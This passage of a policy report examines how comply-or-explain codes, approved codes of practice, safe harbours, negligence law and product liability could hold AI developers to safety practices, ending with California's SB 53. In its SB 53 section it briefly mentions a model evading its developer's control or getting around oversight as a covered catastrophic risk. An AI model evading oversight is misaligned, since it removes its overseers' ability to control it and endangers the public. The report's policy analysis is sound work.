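Much of the fall after 2023 probably comes from one provision, under which companies should align executives' pension contributions with those of other staff. Many companies used to depart from it, often because of existing contracts, but only three did so in the 2025 sample. The companies that now comply spent a few years explaining first, as supporters of the device expect.

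The increase in 2026 is larger than random differences between samples of 100 would normally produce. The 2026 review was the first under a revised code, and the FRC also looked more closely at small companies, which depart from the code slightly more often. The most common departures concerned the chair's independence and length of service, and annual reviews of the board's performance. The FRC welcomes the departures as a use of the code's flexibility. This may be right, but no one can tell from a count of departures whether a company had a good reason or just didn't want to make the effort to comply.

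### Many explanations are empty

Arcot and colleagues also classified the explanations, calling one specific if it contained verifiable facts about the company's circumstances, whether or not those facts were a good reason. In 1998 the engineering group BBA explained that it had no senior independent director because three non-executives had joined within the past year and the board needed time to settle. Reuters, by contrast, wrote in 1999 that it considered such an appointment "to be unnecessary at present", which just restates the decision.

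In 17% of departures, the company gave no explanation, which broke the rule but apparently had no consequences. Arcot and colleagues estimate that of every ten departures from a typical provision, about two had no explanation, six had an unconvincing one and two had a specific one. Explanations became more specific after 2001, perhaps because the collapse of Enron and WorldCom made investors more demanding. The improvement came largely from companies with the worst explanations starting to comply. Individual companies rarely improved an explanation, and most repeated the same one every year until they complied.

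The rest of Europe did no better. In 2009 the consultancy RiskMetrics led a study for the European Commission of 270 listed companies in 18 member states. According to GUBERNA's *Study on Monitoring and Enforcement Practices in Corporate Governance*, the researchers examined the companies' compliance and explanations, and surveyed shareholders, directors' institutes and business associations. In more than 60% of departures from the codes, the company did not explain itself adequately. The Commission concluded that most explanations were unsatisfactory and that many member states did too little to monitor how companies applied the codes. The national samples, averaging 15 companies, are too small to rank countries, but the overall result is clear enough.

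Seidl, Sanderson and Roberts looked at what companies say when they do explain. For *Applying the 'comply-or-explain' principle* (2013), they collected 715 departures from the statements of 257 British and German companies and sorted the explanations into three broad groups:

- **Deficient.** The company only discloses the departure, describes what it does instead, or gives a reason with no content.
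- **Specific to the company.** It points to its size, structure or industry, or to a temporary situation such as a director's resignation.
- **Principled.** It argues that the provision is a bad idea for companies in general.

A principled objection can be more useful to the people who write the code than to shareholders, because it may show that a provision is wrong. It can also be self-serving. The German code recommended that directors pay part of any claim against them themselves instead of leaving it all to the company's insurance. Many companies refused, arguing that this would not make directors more careful. They may have been sincere, but the people making the argument would have had to pay.

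The Commission responded to the RiskMetrics findings with a non-binding recommendation in 2014. According to The Accountant, it asks companies to state which parts of a code they have departed from, how and why they departed, and how they made the decision.

The FRC has published similar advice for years, with limited success. FM magazine's *UK FRC* reports that the 2023 review still found unexplained departures and standard phrases, and that some companies said only when they would comply. In 2025 the FRC paraphrased a weak explanation from a company that had skipped the outside board review the code recommends every three years. The company said an anonymous internal questionnaire was enough to produce honest answers. The FRC would have liked to know when the last outside review took place, why the company had not commissioned one this time, whether it planned another, and what the questionnaire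 had found. The quality of explanations was still inconsistent in 2026.

### Whether companies perform better is disputed

Arcot and colleagues compared the share returns of two groups of companies. The first group followed the code or gave specific explanations for departing from it, while the second departed from it with vague explanations or none. The first group returned about 5% a year more, and the gap exceeded 12% a year among companies of similar size and valuation. Companies that complied did not do significantly better than companies that departed, and those that gave specific explanations did about as well as those that complied.

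Arcot and colleagues suggest that poor explanations are a sign of poor governance, and that investors had not yet noticed the connection. On this reading, a better paragraph in the annual report would not by itself raise the share price by 12%. They acknowledge that they did not control for momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently risen to keep rising. The period also included the technology boom and crash, when returns differed enormously between industries. Factors like these probably account for at least some of the gap, given its size.

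In *Governance Quality in a "Comply or Explain" Governance Disclosure Regime* (2014), Luo and Salterio found that Canadian companies with higher governance scores tended to have a higher market value. The scores gave companies credit for effective alternatives as well as for following the recommended practices, so the result supports the idea that a company can depart from a code and still be well governed. But the causation may run the other way, because successful companies can afford better boards and better lawyers to write their disclosures.

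Dahya and McConnell came closer to isolating the effect of the Cadbury Report. In *Board Composition, Corporate Performance, and the Cadbury Committee Recommendation* (2007), they found that the operating performance of British companies improved after they added outside directors to reach the recommended three, both in absolute terms and relative to similar companies. In Germany, however, Nowak, Rott and Mahr (2005) found that share prices did not respond to companies' declarations about the country's corporate governance code.

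These results do not necessarily conflict, because a recommendation may benefit companies even if investors ignore the annual statement about it. For AI, the comparable question is whether the recommended safety measures work, and studies of company boards cannot show that.

### Box-ticking and passive shareholders

Critics say that comply or explain encourages the box-ticking it was supposed to prevent. Some investors, and the proxy advisers who recommend how they should vote, have hundreds of companies to assess and find it much quicker to count departures from the code than to judge explanations. A company with a good reason to depart may therefore comply anyway to avoid an argument with its shareholders. In a letter to the Financial Times in 2005, the chairman of the publisher Informa complained that some shareholder organisations ignored explanations and others criticised any company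 without a full set of ticks.

Many shareholders also pay little attention to governance until they start losing money. Morrison, a supermarket chain, admitted in its 2004 report that it had no non-executive directors, no audit committee and no formal remuneration committee. It barely explained why, saying for example that the directors were "mindful" of the code and regularly reviewed the situation. Shareholders apparently did not object while the company did well. Then Morrison took over a rival, Safeway, and in July 2004 issued the first profit warning in its history, followed by three more. Under pressure from shareholders, it appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005 and four more by September. By July 2005 its shares had lagged the market by nearly 40%.

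Arcot and colleagues use this case to argue that shareholders usually intervene after the damage is done, and that they then demand compliance instead of a better explanation. In a 2018 survey of board members by the accountancy firm Mazars, 24% did not believe that their shareholders were really interested in governance. In the same survey, 59% of companies had used the freedom to depart from a code.

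Britain has tried to make investors and their advisers better readers of companies' explanations through a second voluntary code, the Stewardship Code. By July 2026, 191 organisations had met its requirements (Umesh, 2026). In March that year, the FRC told investors in new guidance that a well-reasoned explanation is not a governance failure (FRC, 2026). It had made a similar appeal to investors and proxy advisers in November 2024, when it found that explanations could still improve (FRC, 2024). The FRC has had to keep repeating this point more than thirty years after the Cadbury Report, which suggests that many investors still treat departures from the governance code as failures.

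The best defence of comply or explain is that it lets a regulator ask for more than it could impose on everyone by law. Small companies can take longer to comply, and companies in unusual situations can explain why they depart from the code. Meanwhile, the recommended practice becomes normal, and refusing it becomes harder to justify. This process can be slow. The Cadbury Report recommended that directors report publicly on whether their internal controls were effective, but later guidance weakened the recommendation. The current code calls for a declaration on the effectiveness of controls for financial years starting in 2026. Companies began early this time, and 92 of the 100 in the FRC's latest sample reported that they were preparing for it.

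Legislators can also step in when companies refuse for too long. The German code recommended that companies publish each executive's pay, but many large ones refused. Parliament made publication compulsory in 2005, unless shareholders approved an exemption with three-quarters of the votes. In 2009 it required management board members to bear part of the damage themselves when their insurance paid a claim. In both cases, Parliament could already see from the companies' public annual declarations which ones were refusing and why.

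Arcot and colleagues propose a simple way to decide which provisions should stay flexible. They divide the number of specific explanations for departing from a provision by the number of departures with no explanation. A high ratio means companies are using the flexibility for good reasons, while a low one means little would be lost by making the provision compulsory. The ratio was below one for the minimum share of non-executive directors, which 98% of companies already met, and well above one for the senior independent director. The method generously assumes that a specific explanation is usually valid, but it is better than treating a whole code as either law or advice.

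### The Nasdaq rule and the limits of American law

The American stock exchange Nasdaq applied comply or explain to a much more controversial subject, board diversity. A rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved in August 2021 required most Nasdaq-listed companies to have at least two diverse directors or explain why they did not. One was to identify as female and the other as a member of an underrepresented racial or ethnic minority or as LGBTQ+. Nasdaq said it would not judge the merits of explanations, so any company could satisfy the rule by writing one.

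Two conservative groups challenged the SEC's approval. A panel of the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit upheld it in October 2023, but the full court struck the rule down by nine votes to eight on 11 December 2024. An exchange's rules must serve the purposes of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The majority held that these purposes included preventing fraud and manipulation but not disclosure for its own sake, and that the diversity rule had too little to do with them. The dissenting judges thought the SEC had reasonably approved a private exchange's disclosure rule that many investors wanted.

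The judgment leaves comply or explain lawful in the United States. Congress used it in the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which requires companies to disclose whether they have a code of ethics for senior financial officers and, if not, why not. Nasdaq's rule failed because no statute clearly authorised it. An exchange that required AI developers to report on safety testing would face the same objection. Its argument would be stronger if it showed that the tests concerned a financial risk to investors, but harm to the general public might not be enough.

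A clear statute from Congress or a state legislature would avoid this problem but would still raise a constitutional one, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. American courts generally accept requiring companies to disclose plain facts more readily than requiring them to give opinions on a disputed subject. That a company did not have its model tested is a plain fact, but its reasons may be partly opinion. The challengers to the Nasdaq rule raised the First Amendment, but the full court did not need to decide the point.

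### Who would read an AI developer's explanation?

Comply or explain worked best in corporate governance when the people reading companies' explanations had money at stake and votes to protect it. Morrison's shareholders lost money when the board failed. They could also remove its directors, and they eventually used that influence. But if an AI model helps a criminal attack a hospital, most of the harm falls on people who own no shares in the developer. A shareholder might even prefer the developer to skip a test to get the model to market sooner.

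Investors are still the most obvious readers, since they already receive annual reports and can demand more. In 2024, shareholder proposals for reports on AI use won 37.5% of the votes at Apple and 43.3% at Netflix. Both failed, but that is a high level of support for proposals that management opposes. A listing rule would not cover a developer without listed shares, and outside shareholders have little power over a founder with a majority of the votes, such as Mark Zuckerberg at Meta. Investors care about disasters that would ruin the company, but a company can lose no more than it is worth, and the harm to everyone else could be far greater.

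**Large customers** can be quicker and better informed. A bank that pays a developer millions a year can ask why it skipped an outside test, and move to a competitor if the answer is poor. But the bank mainly wants a reliable model that keeps its data safe, and has much less reason to care whether the model helps strangers attack somebody else. Governments are an exception because they buy a lot of software and are responsible for public safety. They could refuse to buy from developers that don't explain themselves.

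Insurers would have to pay for some of the harm a developer causes to others, and they are used to reading company documents closely. An insurer could charge a developer more if it had no good explanation for departing from a code. This depends on insurers being willing to cover the risk. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses to business liability policies to exclude harm from generative AI. Policies also have limits, so an insurer has little reason to worry about losses from a catastrophe above the limit.

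**Regulators** are the only readers on this list whose main job is to protect third parties. They can also read explanations that a developer should not publish. For example, an explanation of why a company has not fixed a security weakness might be very useful to a thief. But a regulator who can reject an explanation and punish the company is no longer really operating comply or explain. The EU already comes closer to this stricter model with companies that have not signed its code of practice, since they must show that their own measures are adequate.

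The best arrangement is probably for the developer to publish a short explanation for investors, customers and journalists and give the full one to a regulator. An official would also have to check the facts, because shareholders cannot tell from an annual report whether a test took place.

### Proposals for AI

AI safety proposals rarely use the term "comply or explain", but several resemble it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes one option in which developers would have to submit a safety case when they deploy one of the most advanced models, but regulators would have no power to punish them or stop the deployment. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators would learn what the leading developers do and could use this to write rules for less advanced systems.

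Requiring a safety case makes a developer explain itself without giving it a code to comply with. This suits a field in which nobody yet knows the best practice, but it loses one advantage of the British system. The British code says that a company should have an audit committee, so a reader of an annual report can see at once when there isn't one, whereas a reader of a long safety case has to notice unaided that an important test is missing, and most won't. The safety case would be easier to use if the developer also had to list its departures from a recognised code.

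*From Principles to Rules* (2024) proposes going further by making broad principles binding, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level. Developers would choose how to meet them, for example through a good safety framework, and regulators could correct inadequate methods. Companies must likewise apply the UK code's principles in their own way. Under the paper's proposal, however, regulators and independent experts would judge compliance instead of shareholders. They would supervise developers closely, test models for dangerous capabilities and verify that companies had followed their own policies. Some officials might work permanently in the developers' offices.

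A proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would leave developers less discretion. In its August plan for federal legislation, ARI (2026) argues that the government should hold every covered developer's published safety framework to minimum federal standards. Under such a law, a developer could not fall below the minimum by explaining why, however good its reasons.

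Weaker versions of comply or explain already exist for AI. Signatories of the Seoul commitments may change their approach if they explain the change publicly, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a justification when they materially change their frameworks. Both cover only changes from a company's own earlier position, so a company whose framework was weak from the start has nothing to explain. Under a common code, it would have to explain every gap between its framework and the code.

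Arcot and colleagues' ratio suggests how a legislator might combine a minimum standard with comply or explain. It is hard to think of a good reason for a leading developer not to control who can copy its model weights, so the law could require this. Testing methods differ between models and change every few months, and a developer may well know a better method than the one in the code, so the law could let developers depart from the testing provisions if they explain why. After a few years, the explanations would show whether a provision was wrong or merely inconvenient.

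### The sample pledge under comply or explain

Suppose a code for AI companies recommends what the hypothetical developer pledged to do, which was to have an outsider run a cyber test before each release and to publish the result. A statute then requires every large developer to report whether it follows the code. This reporting duty covers competitors that never made the pledge, and the original developer cannot escape it by deleting the pledge from its website.

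A developer that had the test done would say so and link to the result. An official might struggle to prove that a claim of compliance was false unless the code defined "outside". But an auditor could check whether a test took place, who carried it out and when.

A developer that skipped the test could lawfully release the model, but it would have to explain why. A poor explanation would be that the company "considers its internal testing to be robust and appropriate". A better one might read:

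> We released the model on 3 March without an outside test because the evaluator we had hired withdrew in February. Our own staff ran the planned exercises, and we have published the results. A second evaluator will finish by 30 April. Until then, only customers whose identity we have checked can use the model for security work.

This gives the reason, the alternative, the duration and what the company is doing about the risk. A reader can verify most of it, and can check on 1 May whether the second test exists. It might still be a bad decision. The developer could have waited eight weeks, and an investor who wanted the revenue might be happy that it didn't.

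The statute should require this explanation on or before the day a model is released, while a regulator or large customer can still react to it. The annual report would be too late. Boards change slowly, so a company can safely reveal in spring that it had no audit committee the previous summer. But a model released in March could be updated several times and used by millions of people before the next annual report.

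The developer could be fined for lying about the test, but admitting that it had not run one would satisfy the statute. A hospital later attacked with the model's help could not then claim compensation under the statute. It could still sue for negligence, and its lawyers would have a published document showing that the developer knew about the recommended test and decided to go ahead without it.

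## Codes as evidence in court: reversed burdens, safe harbours and the standard of care

A voluntary code can decide a court case. Some statutes make a defendant that ignored a code prove that it obeyed the law in another way, while others protect a defendant that followed one. Without such a statute, a judge or jury can still use a code, or the defendant's own published policy, to decide whether the defendant was careless. Several American states have tried to encourage good practice by protecting companies that follow a code, but there is little evidence that this changes what companies do.

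### Approved codes under Britain's 1974 Act

British law requires employers to protect people from the risks of their work, but it often states this duty in general terms. Section 16 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* therefore lets the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator, approve codes of practice that give practical guidance. HSE can write a code itself or approve someone else's. It must consult other public bodies and obtain a minister's consent before it approves a code or withdraws approval.

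Under section 17, failing to follow an approved code is not an offence in itself. The code matters when someone faces prosecution for breaking the law that it explains:

1. The prosecution proves that the defendant did not follow a provision of the code that is relevant to something the prosecution must establish.
2. The court takes that point as proved.
3. The defendant can still win on the point by satisfying the court that it met the legal requirement in some other way.

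For example, employers must make a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risk from legionella, the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease, and HSE has an approved code on the subject. Suppose a hotel's assessment leaves out something the code recommends, and guests fall ill. Because of the code, prosecutors only have to prove the omission, rather than persuade the court that the assessment was unsuitable. The hotel must then show that its assessment was suitable anyway.

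The burden shifts only in criminal proceedings. A guest who sues for compensation must still prove negligence, although the court may treat the code as evidence of what a careful hotel does.

In Britain, 651 employees died at work in 1974, compared with fewer than 150 workers a year recently. The decline of mining and heavy industry explains much of this fall, and nobody can isolate the effect of the codes.

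### Ofcom's codes under the Online Safety Act

Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* protects companies that follow a code more strongly than the EU's presumption of conformity does. Ofcom, the communications regulator, must write codes that recommend ways for social media platforms and search engines to meet their safety duties. Under section 49, a company that takes the recommended measures "is to be treated as complying" with the relevant duty. The EU's presumption can be rebutted with evidence that the company does not comply, but section 49 contains no such exception. If a recommended measure turns out to be weak, a platform that uses it is apparently still treated as complying until Ofcom changes the code.

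Codes with such a strong effect need some political control. Ofcom must consult widely on a draft, a minister can order changes on limited grounds such as national security, and either House of Parliament can reject the draft within 40 days. Each of the main safety duties starts only when the first code on it comes into force. The illegal content duties started on 17 March 2025, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Key online safety measures and status* (2025). Companies therefore never had to meet these duties without a code, but a late code would have delayed the duties.

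A platform may use other measures if it keeps a record of them. Section 23 of the Act requires the record to list the recommended measures that the platform has not taken, what it does instead, and how this meets the duty. The record must also explain how the platform considered free expression and privacy. This is much like "comply or explain", except that the platform doesn't have to publish the explanation.

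The Act does not formally reverse the burden of proof. Under section 50, departing from a code does not by itself make a company liable, but courts must take any relevant provision of the code into account. In practice, a platform that kept no record of its alternatives to the code's measures would have broken section 23 and would find those alternatives difficult to defend.

### Reversing the burden on causation

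A claimant who proves that a company was careless must normally also prove that the carelessness caused the harm. American shipping law has an exception, set out by the Supreme Court in *The Pennsylvania* (1873): a ship that broke a statutory safety rule before a collision had to prove that the breach could not have been a cause.

The European Commission proposed a milder rule for AI in 2022. If a claimant proved that a developer had breached certain duties of care, the court could presume that the breach had led to the system's harmful output, and the developer could rebut that presumption. The Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Both rules depend on a breach of a legal duty, so a legislator would have to extend them to cover a voluntary code.

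### Ohio's defence for data breaches

A safe harbour protects a company from liability, fully or in part, if it followed a named code or standard. Ohio created one in 2018 for companies that suffer data breaches. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, a business can defeat a claim that its poor security led to a breach if it proves that:

- it had a written security programme and complied with it;
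- the programme was designed to protect the information against foreseeable threats and unauthorised access;
- its scale suited the company's size, activities and resources, the sensitivity of the data, and the cost of security tools;
- it reasonably conformed to a recognised framework.

The statute's list of frameworks includes several from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and the ISO 27000 family of international standards. Businesses such as hospitals and banks can rely on certain federal security rules that already bind them. Companies have a year to catch up when a framework is revised, so the law doesn't protect an outdated programme for long.

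This is an affirmative defence, so the defendant must raise and prove it. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *New Ohio Law Creates Safe Harbor for Certain Breach-Related Claims* warns that proof may be difficult, because many of the frameworks are general and tend to lack formal certification. A company might have to argue about the quality of its security for most of a lawsuit before learning whether it was protected. The defence covers only claims in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, so a customer can still sue for breach of contract and an official can enforce a data protection statute.

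A company that ignores the frameworks is no worse off than before 2018. In 2021, Utah adopted a similar defence and Connecticut adopted a weaker one that protects companies only from punitive damages, so victims can still recover their actual losses.

### NIST's AI framework in Texas and Colorado

NIST also publishes an AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to identifying and reducing the risks of AI systems. The text of the Texas AI law, in force since January 2026, is much narrower than the safe harbour that some summaries describe for companies that follow this framework.

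The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* bans companies from developing or deploying AI with certain intentions, such as encouraging suicide or discriminating unlawfully. A defendant is not liable if it discovers its own violation through feedback from others, testing (including red-teaming), following state guidelines, or an internal review. Only a defendant that relies on internal review must also comply substantially with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework.

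The defence is unlikely to matter much, because testing a model rarely reveals what the company intended. Other provisions protect defendants better. Only the state attorney general can sue under the Act, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. The penalty is $10,000–12,000 for a curable violation and $80,000–200,000 for an incurable one, with daily fines for continuing violations. The Act also presumes that companies used reasonable care, whether or not they followed a framework. These protections apply to the state's own cases, not to an injured person's ordinary negligence claim.

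Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have given the NIST framework a larger role. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems. A company that found and fixed a violation would have had a defence if it otherwise complied with NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. But the governor signed a repeal on 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before the Act was due to take effect.

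The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that the new law drops many of the old law's procedural duties, including impact assessments. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), companies must instead tell people when software materially influences important decisions about them, such as whether to hire or lend to them. Someone who receives an unfavourable decision can correct wrong data and ask for human review where this is commercially reasonable. The new law appears to have no defence based on NIST's framework.

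The state attorney general enforces the new law and, until 2030, must usually give companies 60 days to fix a violation, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The attorney general's office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this statement does not bind future enforcement decisions. The Federal Trade Commission has warned that companies that alter AI outputs to comply with such state laws may be deceiving consumers (Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*).

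Companies that adopted NIST's framework to qualify for Colorado's defence may have improved their systems, but they lost the legal benefit before they could use it.

### California's proposal for private certifiers

California considered a much stronger safe harbour for AI than any of these but ended up without one. In the first version of Senator Jerry McNerney's bill SB 813, the attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been a complete defence to any claim except intentional misconduct, even if the victim proved that the developer was careless.

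The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) criticises this approach. Immunity gives companies less reason to be careful and leaves injured people to bear losses they are not responsible for. The certifiers would have audited their own independence, and the attorney general could not have changed their plans. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier. Business groups and consumer lawyers opposed the bill.

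McNerney then weakened the protection in a later version, under which certification created only a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, according to the legislation tracker Plural. By July 2026 the bill proposed a state commission to write voluntary standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not have enough expertise for every industry that uses AI, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

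The governor signed the final version, which does not include the commission, on 9 September 2026. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to develop criteria for designating expert auditors. An auditor may accept a market fee from the company it assesses, but the fee must not depend on the result. Developers do not have to hire an auditor. If someone sues over harm from AI, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A court would probably have treated such an audit the same way without the statute. The wording favours neither side, so a critical audit could help the victim.

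The California Legislature's *AB 316* removes another possible defence by barring a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

### Do safe harbours change what companies do?

The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* supports the original bill because it would have rewarded cooperation and early action and made developers' liability more predictable. This is a serious argument, because a safe harbour can spread a standard without a large inspectorate and make clear to a small company what counts as reasonable care.

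The main danger of a safe harbour is that it protects companies that follow a weak standard. If the old American dresser standard had been a complete safe harbour, parents whose child died under a full dresser on carpet could have lost their case because the dresser had passed a test with empty drawers on a hard floor. Manufacturers would also have had less reason to support a stricter test. In 2024, Florida's governor vetoed a safe harbour for data breaches, partly because he thought it would encourage companies to do the minimum.

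There is little evidence on whether safe harbours lead companies to adopt standards. No good study seems to have measured the effect of Ohio's law, and companies have rarely tested the defence in court. More companies follow security frameworks now than in 2018, but insurers and large customers often demand this regardless of the law.

Maine's experiment with a safe harbour for doctors was not very encouraging. From 1992, the state let doctors in four specialties use compliance with official guidelines as a defence to malpractice claims, while patients could not use the guidelines against them. Many doctors signed up, but they hardly ever used the defence, and the state found no measurable effect on claims. Signing up required little of the doctors, so the high enrolment doesn't show that they changed how they treated patients.

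A full safe harbour for AI would be premature because standards for testing the most capable models are new and change quickly. Connecticut's approach is safer, since victims keep their right to compensation if the standard proves inadequate. A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care would be a stronger reward, but it should expire unless someone reviews the standard regularly.

### Industry custom and The T.J. Hooper

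Where there is no special statute, a claimant in a negligence case must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Courts often consider industry practice, but it is not decisive.

The leading American case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), concerns two tugs that were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928. Two barges sank in a gale off New Jersey. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, and other tugs that received them took shelter, but these two had no working receivers. Few tug companies supplied receivers at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway, because the devices were cheap and reasonably reliable. He wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

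Hand later expressed the underlying idea as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under it, a defendant is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose an outside cyber test costs $500,000 and would reduce the probability of a $200 million attack by one percentage point. The test would prevent an expected loss of $2 million, so skipping it would be negligent. But nobody can estimate that percentage with much confidence for AI, and a court would probably give more weight to what other developers do.

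Custom in AI is still mixed. Only half of the companies that signed the White House commitments could show any external red-teaming by the end of 2024. A developer that skipped it could point to the signatories that showed none, and a claimant could reply, as in *The T.J. Hooper*, that those companies were careless too.

In claims over defective products, some American courts give industry standards even less weight. In 2023 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a scaffold manufacturer even though the trial judge had not let the jury hear that the scaffold met industry standards. The claim was about whether the scaffold was defective, which it could have been even if the manufacturer had taken all reasonable care.

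### When a company breaks its own policy

A claimant may also want to show the jury that the defendant broke its own safety policy. The policy can show that the defendant knew about a risk and considered a precaution feasible. But it doesn't necessarily show what the law requires, because a company may set itself a higher standard.

American courts disagree about how a company's private rules should bear on the standard of care. Virginia's courts have refused since 1915 to let such rules set the standard, partly because this would penalise companies that try to be especially careful. Many other states let the jury consider the rules as one piece of evidence.

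Indiana's Supreme Court took the second approach in 2002, in a case about a customer who had slipped on a puddle at a Wal-Mart. It held that the jury could consider the store's manual, but that the trial judge was wrong to tell jurors that the manual reflected what Wal-Mart regarded as ordinary care. The court ordered a new trial.

If juries never see a safety policy, a company can advertise it without much legal risk. But if they see it and treat it as the legal minimum, lawyers will advise companies to promise less, perhaps by replacing "we will test" with "we intend to test". METR has already found many such statements of intent in developers' safety frameworks. Indiana's compromise seems right, although jurors may struggle to ignore a broken promise once they have read it.

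### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

European law will soon make it easier for people to claim compensation for harm from AI. Directive 2024/2853 applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules continue to cover older ones. A manufacturer is liable for damage from a defective product even if it was not careless. The new directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

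Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but they get more help than before. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses, or if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

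Breaking a voluntary code does not trigger any of them. A breach of the EU's AI Act might, but courts have not yet decided which of the Act's duties count as safety requirements for this purpose. Following a voluntary code is not a defence either, though it may help to show that a product was as safe as people were entitled to expect.

In most cases, manufacturers have a defence if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A good code could make this defence harder to prove, because a developer can hardly claim that a defect was impossible to find if the code describes a test that would have exposed it.

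### The sample pledge in court

Suppose a criminal uses one of the hypothetical developer's models to break into a hospital's network. The legal effect of the promised outside test would vary considerably, assuming in the first three rows that legislators had extended these devices to AI and that the relevant code or framework included the test:

| Route | Developer had the test done | Developer skipped the test |
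|---|---|---|
| Approved code, as in the 1974 Act | No guaranteed protection, but prosecutors would lack the shortcut | Must prove in a criminal case that it met the legal duty in another way |
| Code that counts as compliance, as in the Online Safety Act | The regulator treats it as having met the duty | Must record what it did instead and how this met the duty |
| Safe harbour, as in Ohio | Can defeat the hospital's negligence claim if it proves that it followed the rest of the framework too | Has no special defence, but no additional liability |
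| Texas AI law | Escapes a state penalty for a violation that the test revealed | The state must still prove a violation, usually including intent |
| California's SB 813 | An audit under a recognised standard is relevant evidence | Not liable for that reason alone |
| Ordinary negligence | Has evidence of care | The hospital can point to competitors that run such tests and, in many states, to the pledge |
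| EU Product Liability Directive | Has no automatic defence | Faces no presumption unless it also broke a mandatory safety requirement |

In a negligence case, the hospital might find causation the hardest element to prove. It would have to show that an outside evaluator would probably have found the dangerous capability, and that the developer would then have delayed the release or added safeguards. The developer could answer that it had promised only to test and publish, not to act on the result. Reversing the burden of proof on causation would help the hospital, because the developer would have to prove that the test would have made no difference.

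The hospital could not claim under the new directive, because only individuals can. A patient injured when the attack shut down equipment could sue, and the criminal's involvement would not by itself reduce the developer's liability. But the patient would have to show that the model was defective, and no court has yet decided how much help a general-purpose model can give a criminal before it counts as defective.

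The promise to publish also creates a legal risk for the developer. If the developer published an alarming result and released the model anyway, the hospital could use the report to prove that the developer knew of the danger. A developer that kept the result private might have to hand it over during the lawsuit, but one that never ran the test would have nothing to disclose. To remove the incentive to skip the test, the law has to make skipping it at least as risky as publishing a bad result.

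## Laws that hold developers to their own safety frameworks

California, New York and Illinois require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. California's law, SB 53, came first. It makes a developer's own promises legally binding, but the developer still writes them and can weaken them at any time if it publishes a reason. The maximum fine for a violation is $1 million, roughly ten minutes of OpenAI's revenue.

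### Which companies and risks SB 53 covers

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. The act (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. That threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes that a model has systemic risk. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

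Only large developers need a framework. Smaller ones must still publish a short report with each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one that ignored these duties would break the law without risking a fine under it.

The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage to property. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft; or by evading the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack in which a criminal directs the model through every step therefore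 seems to fall outside the definition, however much damage it causes.

### What the framework must contain

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The document has to describe how the company approaches:

- using national and international standards and industry best practice;
- setting thresholds for when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
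- reducing those risks;
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
- updating the framework;
- protecting unreleased model weights;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- internal governance, so that staff actually carry out these processes;
- risks from its own use of its models, including a model that gets around oversight.

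The word "approaches" gives companies a lot of freedom. A company could probably satisfy the requirement on third parties by writing that it decides case by case whether to use outside evaluators, and it would then have nothing specific to comply with. The law also sets no level of risk at which a company must hold back a model.

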